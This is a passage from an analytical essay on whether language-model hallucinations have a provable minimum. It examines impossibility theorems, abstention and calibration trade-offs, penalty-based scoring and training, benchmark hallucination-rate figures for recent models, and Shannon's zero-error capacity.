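Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a much broader claim. He treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some private knowledge, who compete to influence the answer. He then proves that no model can have all four of these properties when its parts hold different relevant knowledge:

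- Truthfulness: each part does best by reporting its knowledge accurately.
- Conservation of information: the contributions of all the parts add up to zero.
- Revelation of relevant knowledge: no part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing it.
- Knowledge-constrained optimality: the answer is as close to the truth as the available knowledge permits.

Three of these are plainly desirable. Conservation is the odd one out, and all three of his proofs work by showing that it fails.

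The first proof relies on Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's theorem about auctions. For honest bidding to be the best strategy, each bidder has to pay for the effect of its bid on the others. In Karpowicz's scheme, these payments are never negative and some are positive, so they cannot add up to zero. But in an ordinary auction the seller receives the payments, so the total paid equals the total received. Karpowicz includes such a recipient in a numerical example, where two parts contribute one and two units and the final layers absorb three. If the proof also had a recipient, the contradiction would disappear.

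The other proofs have a recipient but measure contributions differently. In the third, about transformers, a toy model has to continue "The quick brown". One part gives "fox" a probability of 48% and another gives it about 15%. The complete model gives it 38%, which is higher than the two parts' average of 31%. Karpowicz concludes that the extra confidence has no basis in the knowledge encoded in the parts. Although "fox" is correct, he calls the prediction a lucky hallucination.

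This wrongly treats averaging as the only legitimate way to combine evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of being ill before taking two independent tests. One test alone would raise the probability to 80%, and the other alone would raise it to 60%. The average is 70%, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives 86%, because both tests are evidence of illness. A doctor who reported 86% would be hallucinating by Karpowicz's standard. His proof also doesn't depend on whether the final answer is true, so even a model that was always right would violate conservation.

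There is good reason to give up this property in a useful system. In another theorem, Karpowicz assumes that the parts hold independent knowledge and that no contribution is negative. If the contributions add up to zero, each must then be zero, so no part adds anything relevant to the answer.

Karpowicz's opening example shows how little the other three properties conflict. Someone asks a model how talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not about the outcome. He agrees that an answer stating those facts and admitting that the outcome is unknown would be truthful and use the available knowledge, but he objects that users may find it irritating and prefer a decisive answer. A company can find out how many of its customers feel that way, and the theorem does not require it to give them an invented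 outcome.

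## What does abstention remove, and what does it cost?

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote OpenAI's preprint, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. This is clearly right if "I don't know" does not count as an error, so the issue is how many questions an error-free model can still answer.

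OpenAI adds that recognising ignorance can take less ability than answering. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, but a model that has learned some has to judge each of its answers separately.

### Provable, refutable or neither

For some kinds of question, no program can make this judgement perfectly. Imamura studies programs that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". He calls a program sound if none of its definite answers is wrong, and says it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to all of them. He proves that for certain pairs of sets, no program that always halts can be sound and cover both.

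His example is a formal theory, with axioms and rules for deriving proofs that a program can check. The theory has to be consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic with addition and multiplication. A sentence is provable if the axioms imply it, and refutable if they imply its negation. The program has to answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. Some sentences are neither, and the program may abstain on those.

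Suppose a program could do this. Using Kurt Gödel's methods, we can write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "the program does not answer 'yes' to G".

1. If the program answers "yes", then G is false. The theory can prove that it is false by retracing the program's calculation, so G is refutable and the program should have said "no".
2. If the program answers "no" or abstains, then G is true. The theory can prove this in the same way, so G is provable and the program should have said "yes".

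The program fails in both cases. Logicians call the two sets computably inseparable, because no program can sort sentences into two groups with all the provable ones in the first and all the refutable ones in the second.

A program that works through every possible proof will eventually settle each sentence that has a proof or a refutation, and it will never be wrong. On other sentences, it will run for ever without outputting "I don't know". Adding a time limit makes it a sound program that abstains when time runs out, but it then covers only the sentences with a short enough proof or refutation. A longer limit covers more sentences, but Imamura's theorem implies that no limit, and no cleverer rule for giving up, covers every sentence that has a proof or refutation.

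The obstacle disappears in simpler theories. An algorithm can decide every sentence of Presburger arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication. Alfred Tarski found such an algorithm for the standard theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. Imamura notes that the existence of an algorithm does not show whether an actual language model will answer correctly, and that his theorem does not estimate hallucination rates. The theorem matters for a system that has to settle arbitrary mathematical statements, but not for questions about a birthday or a court case, where the drawback of abstention is statistical.

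### Which answers are wrong?

In the earlier birthday example, one model made no errors because it abstained on exactly the birthdays missing from its training data. A real model has no list of its training data, so it has to use some measure of its confidence to decide when to abstain. Good calibration is not enough to make that decision well. The table shows two perfectly calibrated models that each answer 100 questions.

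| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 60% on every question | 90% on 50 questions, 30% on the other 50 |
| Result if it answers everything | 60 right, 40 wrong | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| Result if it answers only when at least 80% confident | No answers | 45 right, 5 wrong |

Model A's confidence scores reflect how many of its answers are wrong, but not which ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar model to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination. In the studies the paper reviews, the AUROC was mostly between 0.70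 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions.

In a simulation published in May 2026, Yona and colleagues measured how many right answers a model loses when it abstains to avoid errors. They generated confidence scores for 25,000 imaginary answers, of which 25% were wrong. Right answers tended to get higher scores than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped, as they do in measurements by Nakkiran and colleagues. Yona and colleagues then adjusted the scores to make the calibration almost perfect. To reduce wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the imaginary model still had to discard 52% of its right answers.

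The model would then answer about 36% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about one in eight of its answers would still be wrong. A user might reasonably want only 5% of the answers to be wrong. With the same score distributions, the model would have to discard about 97% of its right answers to achieve this.

Abstention loses far fewer right answers when the scores better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.71. Yona and colleagues put the loss at about 28% of right answers for an AUROC of 0.85, and at less than 5% for 0.95 or above. They know of no method that comes close to 0.95 on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

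These numbers come from invented distributions, and two sets of scores with the same AUROC can lose different shares of correct answers at a given error rate. Yona and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that discrimination must stay poor, and they acknowledge that other researchers think models contain more information about what is true than current methods can extract. The 52% therefore illustrates how much abstention can lose, but nobody has proved that it is a minimum.

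Yona and colleagues would rather have models express doubt than withhold so many right answers. If a model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them withholds about 60 right answers. It could instead give the answers and say that it is unsure. They propose to count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning would not be one. But a warning on every answer would not help a user decide which ones to check. They also measure how well a model's wording matches its confidence. A score of 0.5 means the two are unrelated, and the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Even a model with a perfect score would give no warning when it is confident and wrong.

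### Why guessing pays

A model may also guess because its developers have rewarded guessing. Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that says "I don't know" gets nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if every answer scores 1 or 0 and abstentions score 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

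A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. Someone who has a probability p of being right can expect an answer to score

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average with a penalty of 1, but loses 0.6 with a penalty of 3. Partial credit for abstaining also raises the threshold. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, the threshold is again 75%.

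Examiners have long used such penalties, and several hallucination tests use them too. Kalai and colleagues think these tests have little influence because developers care more about the main benchmarks. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even its marking guide might rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. In its preprint, OpenAI therefore called for changing how existing benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests.

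The preprint also proposed stating, in each question's instructions, the penalty for a wrong answer and how confident the model should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric in the *Nature* version. Without it, the model has no information about whether a wrong answer loses zero points or nine. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess in a quiz and abstain when someone asks about the load limit of a lift.

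Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA illustrate the difference. Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. The older o4-mini was more accurate, with 20.6% right, but it got 76.8% wrong. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining, not from knowing less. Compared with guessing, abstaining lowered its right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points, which is nearly ten errors avoided for each right answer lost.

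### Two answers to each question

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. They ran the experiment in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

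The published results are scores, but error rates can be calculated from them. With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is the share of right answers. With a penalty of 1, it is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the second score from the first therefore gives the share of wrong answers, which for GPT-5 is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44 without the check and 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14 with it. The table gives the results for all four models when the questions did not mention scoring. Because the published scores have two decimal places, the calculated error rates could be off by about one percentage point.

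| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check avoided roughly two to four errors for each right answer it discarded. For GPT-5, it removed 68% of the wrong answers and only 14% of the right ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, removing the same share of errors would also remove nearly 40% of the right answers. So for this model and these questions, abstention discarded a much smaller share of right answers than it would in the simulation.

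A quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong. The check cannot catch an error the model makes both times, so a model that always gives the same wrong date for the same person, like one of the models in the birthday example, would pass every time.

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer competing on an accuracy leaderboard would have reason to reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check instead raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and improved the other three models' scores. With an open rubric, it improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

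With a penalty of 0, the open rubric instructs the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. GPT-5's score rose from 0.50 to 0.51. This shows that a second answer can help a model guess, but not that abstaining can improve accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and warn against using it to rank the models, since they used default settings and did not adjust for cost. They acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so questions without a rubric are closer to ordinary use. Their three categories of right, wrong and no answer leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess". The experiment tested only which scoring rules reward the check, so it is still a prediction that developers would build more reliable models if the main benchmarks changed.

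### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

An open rubric works as intended only if a model adjusts its behaviour to the penalty. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025) found that models responded less to penalties. They told eleven leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and tested them on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

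The wording of a prompt can affect abstention more than the penalty does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open rubrics on twelve versions of four small open models (3 billion to 8 billion parameters). With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, raising the threshold also made the models abstain slightly less.

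These models are much weaker than those in the *Nature* experiment, so the result may not apply to the best current systems. Moon found a similarly weak response in eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. If a benchmark reported only how often a model abstains, readers could mistake a reaction to the phrase "I abstain" for good judgement about risk.

Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its answer was right, corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and gave the answer only if the corrected estimate exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this method answered 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" instruction, the models answered only 7% of questions, and 82% of those answers were right. The external method did better under the scoring rule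 because it answered far more questions.

The correction may not carry over to new questions. When Moon derived it from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than abstaining on everything. With the two sets swapped, the correction made the models too cautious but still useful. A company that sets a threshold this way needs labelled examples of its own customers' questions.

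### Penalties during training

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that developers have to apply the penalty during training. In a common post-training method, a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which rewards guessing just as accuracy benchmarks do. Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, and trained a separate model for each value of L.

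They tried this with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduced errors by about 5 percentage points and right answers by about 1 point. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points and right answers by about 25 more. The model could identify many of its worst guesses, so it avoided the first errors while losing few right answers, but to avoid more errors it had to give up answers that were usually right. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every puzzle.

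*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several models and data sets. It concludes that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

A single model that adjusts to any penalty would be more convenient than a separate model for each one. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one that received the penalty in its prompt. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it performed worse than the specialised models. Developers could use open rubrics to detect this weakness, but not to work out how to fix it.

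### Is the architecture to blame?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject OpenAI's explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer only continues text plausibly and has no access to the world, so it cannot detect when it lacks the facts. In their view, rewarding "I don't know" teaches the model another phrase to reproduce but gives it no way to tell when the phrase is appropriate. They conclude that only an external system can eliminate hallucinations.

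The SimpleQA results are strong evidence against the claim that a model has no such basis. If agreement between two answers were unrelated to truth, the check would have removed the same proportion of right and wrong answers. For GPT-5, it removed wrong answers at nearly five times the rate of right ones, and the model itself judged whether the answers agreed. A signal can be useful without being knowledge of the world in Ackermann and Emanuilov's philosophical sense.

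Their claim about what remains is better supported. In their experiments, an external program checked each claim against a structured database and forced the model to abstain if the claim failed. They report that this prevented all false answers. A consistency check can't prevent them all, because some errors are consistent. But the external program can approve only claims its database supports, so a model that relies on it must abstain on every true claim missing from the database.

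A more modest criticism is that benchmark reform would solve only part of the problem. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees that four of the most widely used benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. But it argues that changing the scoring directly affects training only where developers also train models on the benchmark, and that models would still need separate training in honesty.

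### Who wants to hear "I don't know"?

Wei Xing, a university lecturer whose article ScienceAlert republished, objects that incentives outside the laboratory also favour guessing. Users want confident answers, and a model needs more computing to estimate its uncertainty. The check in the *Nature* experiment, for example, requires two answers and a comparison where an ordinary chatbot would write just one. Xing expects the extra cost to remain even if computing becomes cheaper.

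Xing also predicts that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. The researcher Erik Velldal partly disagrees in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* He says people want clear answers, but not wrong ones, though he agrees that an overly cautious model would not be much use. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. Those users' preferences may not predict what a hospital or a law firm would pay for.

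When a model abstains, the system can pass the question on. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their models in a chain, starting with the most cautious, so that each one received the questions the previous model had declined. On MATH, the chain got 90.0% of problems right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. But the last model in the chain had learned to answer everything, so the error rate was only slightly lower than that of a single model trained without penalties. To avoid these errors, the chain would have to end with a person or a reliable database, or leave some questions unanswered.

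## How low have measured error rates gone?

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) called this "a meaningful error floor". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard lists the figure, rounded to 4%, for Carbon at its medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, which lets the model reason longer before answering, the rate was 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). These percentages are not shares of all questions, and no theorem predicts them.

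### What the percentage is a share of

AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once and without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company publishes three numbers for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
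- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. These include questions it declined and questions it answered only partly.
- The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions.

At high reasoning, Carbon got 58% of the questions right. It therefore missed 42%, and 11% of 42% is 4.6%, so it gave wrong answers to about 4.6% of all questions. The model with the highest accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12%. Per 1,000 questions, this comes to:

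| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 580 | 790 |
| Wrong | 46 | 120 |
| Declined or partly right | 374 | 90 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 4.6% | 12% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7.3% | 13% |

Fable 5.2's published rate is five times Carbon's, but its rate in the last row is less than twice Carbon's. The last row is what matters to someone who has received an answer and wonders whether it is false. Fable 5.2 also answered 210 more questions correctly. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores well above Carbon. With a penalty of 3, their scores are about equal. With a penalty of 9, Carbon scores about 17 per 100 questions and Fable 5.2 about −29.

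The published hallucination rate can rise when a model improves, because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined. Suppose a model gets 500 questions right and 100 wrong, and declines 400. Its rate is 100/500, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 300 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 800 right and still gets 100 wrong, but its rate rises to 100/200, or 50%.

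The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, but reports often treat it as a share of all answers. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divided GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concluded that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so the model gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 for each right one. Similarly, Voss writes that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". Voss puts Carbon among the models that got at least 45% of questions right, so its wrong answers made up no more than about 2.3% of the total.

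### Knowing more or declining more

When Artificial Analysis launched the test, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Most have improved since. The next table follows three companies' models on the original version of the test and shows wrong answers as a share of all questions. The "Wrong" and "Neither" columns are calculated from published figures and could be off by about a percentage point.

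| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Published hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

From Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro and then Gemini 4 Argon, wrong answers fell from 40% to 8% of all questions. Right answers also fell slightly, so the whole improvement came from declining to answer more often. The figures come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* for Gemini 3 Pro, from Live in the Future and a leaderboard by Artificial Analysis for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrong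 answers fell by 18 points, while right answers rose by 6 and responses that were neither right nor wrong rose by 12. Better knowledge can therefore account for about a third of that fall.

Two newer Anthropic models, by contrast, answered more questions than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had the highest accuracy the company had measured. But compared with Fable 5, its shares of right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so its net score did not change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 overall, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain.

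Fable 5.2 appears to have improved mainly through better knowledge. It had a net score of 67 on the newer version of the test. Opus 5.5 had led on that version in October with 48, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and the company had measured Fable 5.1 by then, so Fable 5.1 cannot have scored higher than 48. Fable 5.2 declined or partly answered about 9% of questions, the same share as Fable 5.1 on the older version. The questions differ, so comparing shares across versions gives only a rough idea of the change, but a large fall in errors with no more abstention is what better knowledge would produce.

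Among models whose weights are public, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy correlates strongly with size, as one would expect if memory limits how many facts a model can store. The hallucination rate correlates much less with size. On one version of the leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have reached 1% by declining nearly all the rest.

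In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that most progress on factual questions had come from putting more facts into models, and that models had improved little at recognising what they don't know. Argon is an exception. On version 1.1 of the test, it got 48% of the questions right and about 2% wrong, so about 4% of its answers were wrong. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model had to discard 52% of its right answers to reduce its wrong answers to 5% of all questions. Argon gave fewer wrong answers than that and still answered half the questions on a difficult test. We don't know how many right answers it withheld, but its successor Carbon, at high reasoning, got 10 percentage points more of the questions right and 2 or 3 points more wrong.

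Carbon's hallucination rate was higher at the high reasoning setting than at the medium one. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucinations or made models less likely to abstain. They suggest that training rewards a model for completing a line of reasoning, even when the model has no good way to determine whether the conclusion is true.

### Errors on easy questions

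The questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 18 models on tasks that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. The best five models got 96% to 98% of individual prompts right, but on average they got all four versions right in only 85.8% of groups.

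Much of that drop comes from multiplication. A model that gets 97% of prompts right and fails at random will get four in a row right about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still useful, because someone who relies on a model for a routine job needs it to succeed every time. The drop also means that the errors are spread over many groups, not confined to a few that the models always fail.

Kelly and colleagues call this lower figure the "reliability floor", meaning a level of performance they want developers to raise, not a minimum error rate. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. But for every group, each of the top five models got the answer right at least once in four tries. The theorems about missing facts and uncomputable functions don't rule out counting mugs correctly, and the models'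 successes suggest that these errors can be reduced.

### With the facts at hand

A model with a search tool no longer has to remember rare facts, but it can still search for the wrong thing or misreport what it finds.

Artificial Analysis gives an example of the first problem. A programmer who asks about "MCP" usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that hasn't learned this meaning may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Yona and colleagues argue that a model also needs to recognise its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust a result that contradicts what it learned in training. They also say current search agents lack this ability and use tools more often than they need to.

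Summarisation tests isolate the second problem, since the model receives the text it has to summarise. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain the errors, and a better search engine would not remove them. Voss cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara, updated in July 2026, with hallucination rates of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Live in the Future gives 0.7% for the best models. However, some of these "hallucinations" may be true statements that the source does not support.

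A product that combines searching and reporting can fail at both. According to Mr Branding (2025), a marketing blog, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of its test cases, regardless of language or region. Misrepresentation is a broader category than false statements, so this figure isn't comparable to the hallucination rates above. Voss also describes research by the firm First Page Sage on platforms that cite sources. On the three lowest-ranked platforms, a citation was more likely to be wrong than the answer it supported, so a link is weak evidence that a model has checked its answer.

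None of these results measures how many errors a search tool removes. Measuring that requires the same model to answer the same questions with and without the tool, much as Kalai and colleagues tested their consistency check. The search comparison should also report how often the model abstains, because it may decline to answer when the tool finds nothing.

The evidence from law and medicine is harder to interpret. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. This shows that the harm is growing, but not that models invent citations more often. The number of lawyers using models may have grown faster than the number of cases, and judges and opposing lawyers may have become better at noticing invented citations. Calculating an error rate would require a count of all the citations that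 models supplied.

Live in the Future gives hallucination rates for the best models of 18.7% on legal questions and 15.6% on medical ones, which it attributes to a report by the company Suprmind. Voss mentions studies that found rates above 60% in clinical and legal settings without extra safeguards. Neither article explains which questions the models received or whether abstentions count in the denominator, so the figures do not establish a typical rate for either field, let alone a minimum. Yona and colleagues cite a more precise result for medicine by Savage and colleagues, who tested how well GPT-4's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The best AUROC they found was 0.79, which is within the usual range for general factual questions. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the result measures how well it recognises errors, not how many it makes.

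Legal work also needs a different kind of test, because a long document can be mostly right and still contain an invented case. Artificial Analysis runs one with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Judges compare each document with its sources, and a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### How to recognise a floor

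If a theorem's floor limits real models, their error rates should stop falling at roughly the predicted level across different model sizes and training methods. That level should change when the data changes in a way that moves the floor.

The theorem by Kalai and colleagues is precise enough to test in this way. The test would require a model that remains calibrated, open training data in which to count how often each fact appears, and questions that arise as often as they do in that data. In the earlier birthday example, with a singleton rate of 20%, the best models should level off at an error rate between 18.9% and 20%. With a new data set of the same size and a singleton rate of 10%, they should level off between about 9% and 10%. A plateau that stayed at 19% would need another explanation. Miao and Kearns came closest to this test when they varied the monofact rate in small models,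 but they did not look for a common plateau across training methods.

None of the series from Artificial Analysis shows such a plateau. Google's wrong answers fell from 40% to 8% of all questions on one version of the test, and the best net score on the next version rose from 48 to 67 within weeks. Even a plateau on this test could not confirm the theorem's floor. Outsiders cannot count the singletons because the companies do not publish their training data, and the models can abstain, which removes the floor.

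A slow decline can also look like a plateau for years. In this invented example, one series of models approaches a floor of 10%, while the other has no floor and keeps improving ever more slowly:

| Model generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at 10% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 11.3% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| No floor | 20.0% | 15.2% | 12.9% | 11.5% | 10.5% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

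In the first row, the error rate moves halfway to 10% with each generation. In the second, it is 20% divided by the generation number to the power 0.4. Over the first five generations, the two rows never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points. That difference is too small to detect with a 3,000-question test, which measures an error rate of 12% to within about 1.2 points. By the tenth generation the difference would probably be large enough to detect, but few tests stay in use that long without changes.

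Changes to a test can create a false plateau in error rates. When Artificial Analysis replaced its original test with version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy. Removing them keeps the test useful for comparing new models, but if the company does this repeatedly, error rates may stay level while the models get better. Finding a floor therefore requires a fixed set of questions.

Mistakes in the answer key are harder to rule out, because they affect all models whatever their data or design. If the key is wrong on 90 of 3,000 questions, a perfect model that answers every question will be marked wrong on 3% of them. As models improve, their measured error rates will all seem to level off near 3%.

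Something like this may have happened to Argon. Its hallucination rate was 15% on the original test and 4% on version 1.1, and its wrong answers fell from about 8% to 2% of all questions. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly moved, from 51% to 50%. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed easy questions, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or erroneous. If 5% of the original questions were faulty, they could explain most of Argon's original errors but only about a quarter of Astra's, so correcting them would have lowered Argon's rate far more. The effect of these corrections can't be separated from that of the new questions using the published figures. Someone could investigate by checking the questions on which several unrelated models gave the same "wrong" answer, since the answer key is most likely to be wrong there.

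## When has an impossibility proof been a good reason to stop?

No published test results show error rates levelling off at a floor that a theorem predicts. The theorems are still true, so a funder may wonder whether such proofs have ever been a good reason to give up. Communications engineers, programmers and the Paris Academy of Sciences have had to decide what to do about goals that nobody could reach exactly.

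### Sending bits over a noisy line

Suppose a line carries bits, each a 0 or a 1, and flips 10% of them at random. To send one bit more reliably, the sender can transmit it three times and the receiver can take the majority. The result is wrong only if at least two copies flip, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With five copies, the probability of error is 0.86%. More copies reduce it further but never to zero, because the noise could flip every copy.

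No cleverer code can avoid this. Shannon (1956), in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel*, calls two inputs adjacent if the same output can come from either. If every pair of inputs is adjacent, as on this line, any code with at least two messages has an error probability of at least

((M − 1)/M) × pⁿ

where M is the number of messages, n is the number of transmissions per message, and p is the smallest probability above zero with which any input produces any output (here 0.1). The line's zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information without any errors, is therefore zero. But with two messages and 100 transmissions, this minimum error probability is only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰¹.

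Zero-error capacity depends on which inputs the receiver could confuse, not on how often it confuses them. It is zero whether a line flips 10% of its bits or one bit in a trillion. The diagonal theorems about hallucination also don't account for how often errors happen.

Engineers needed a measure that takes frequency into account, and Shannon had already supplied one. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, describes the task as reproducing a message "either exactly or approximately". The ordinary capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which the probability of error can approach zero without having to reach it. For this line, it is

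1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits per transmission

Repetition falls far short of that:

| Method | Transmissions per bit of message | Errors per bit of message |
|---|---|---|
| Send once | 1 | 10% |
| Three copies | 3 | 2.8% |
| Five copies | 5 | 0.86% |
| 23 copies | 23 | About 1 in 2 million |
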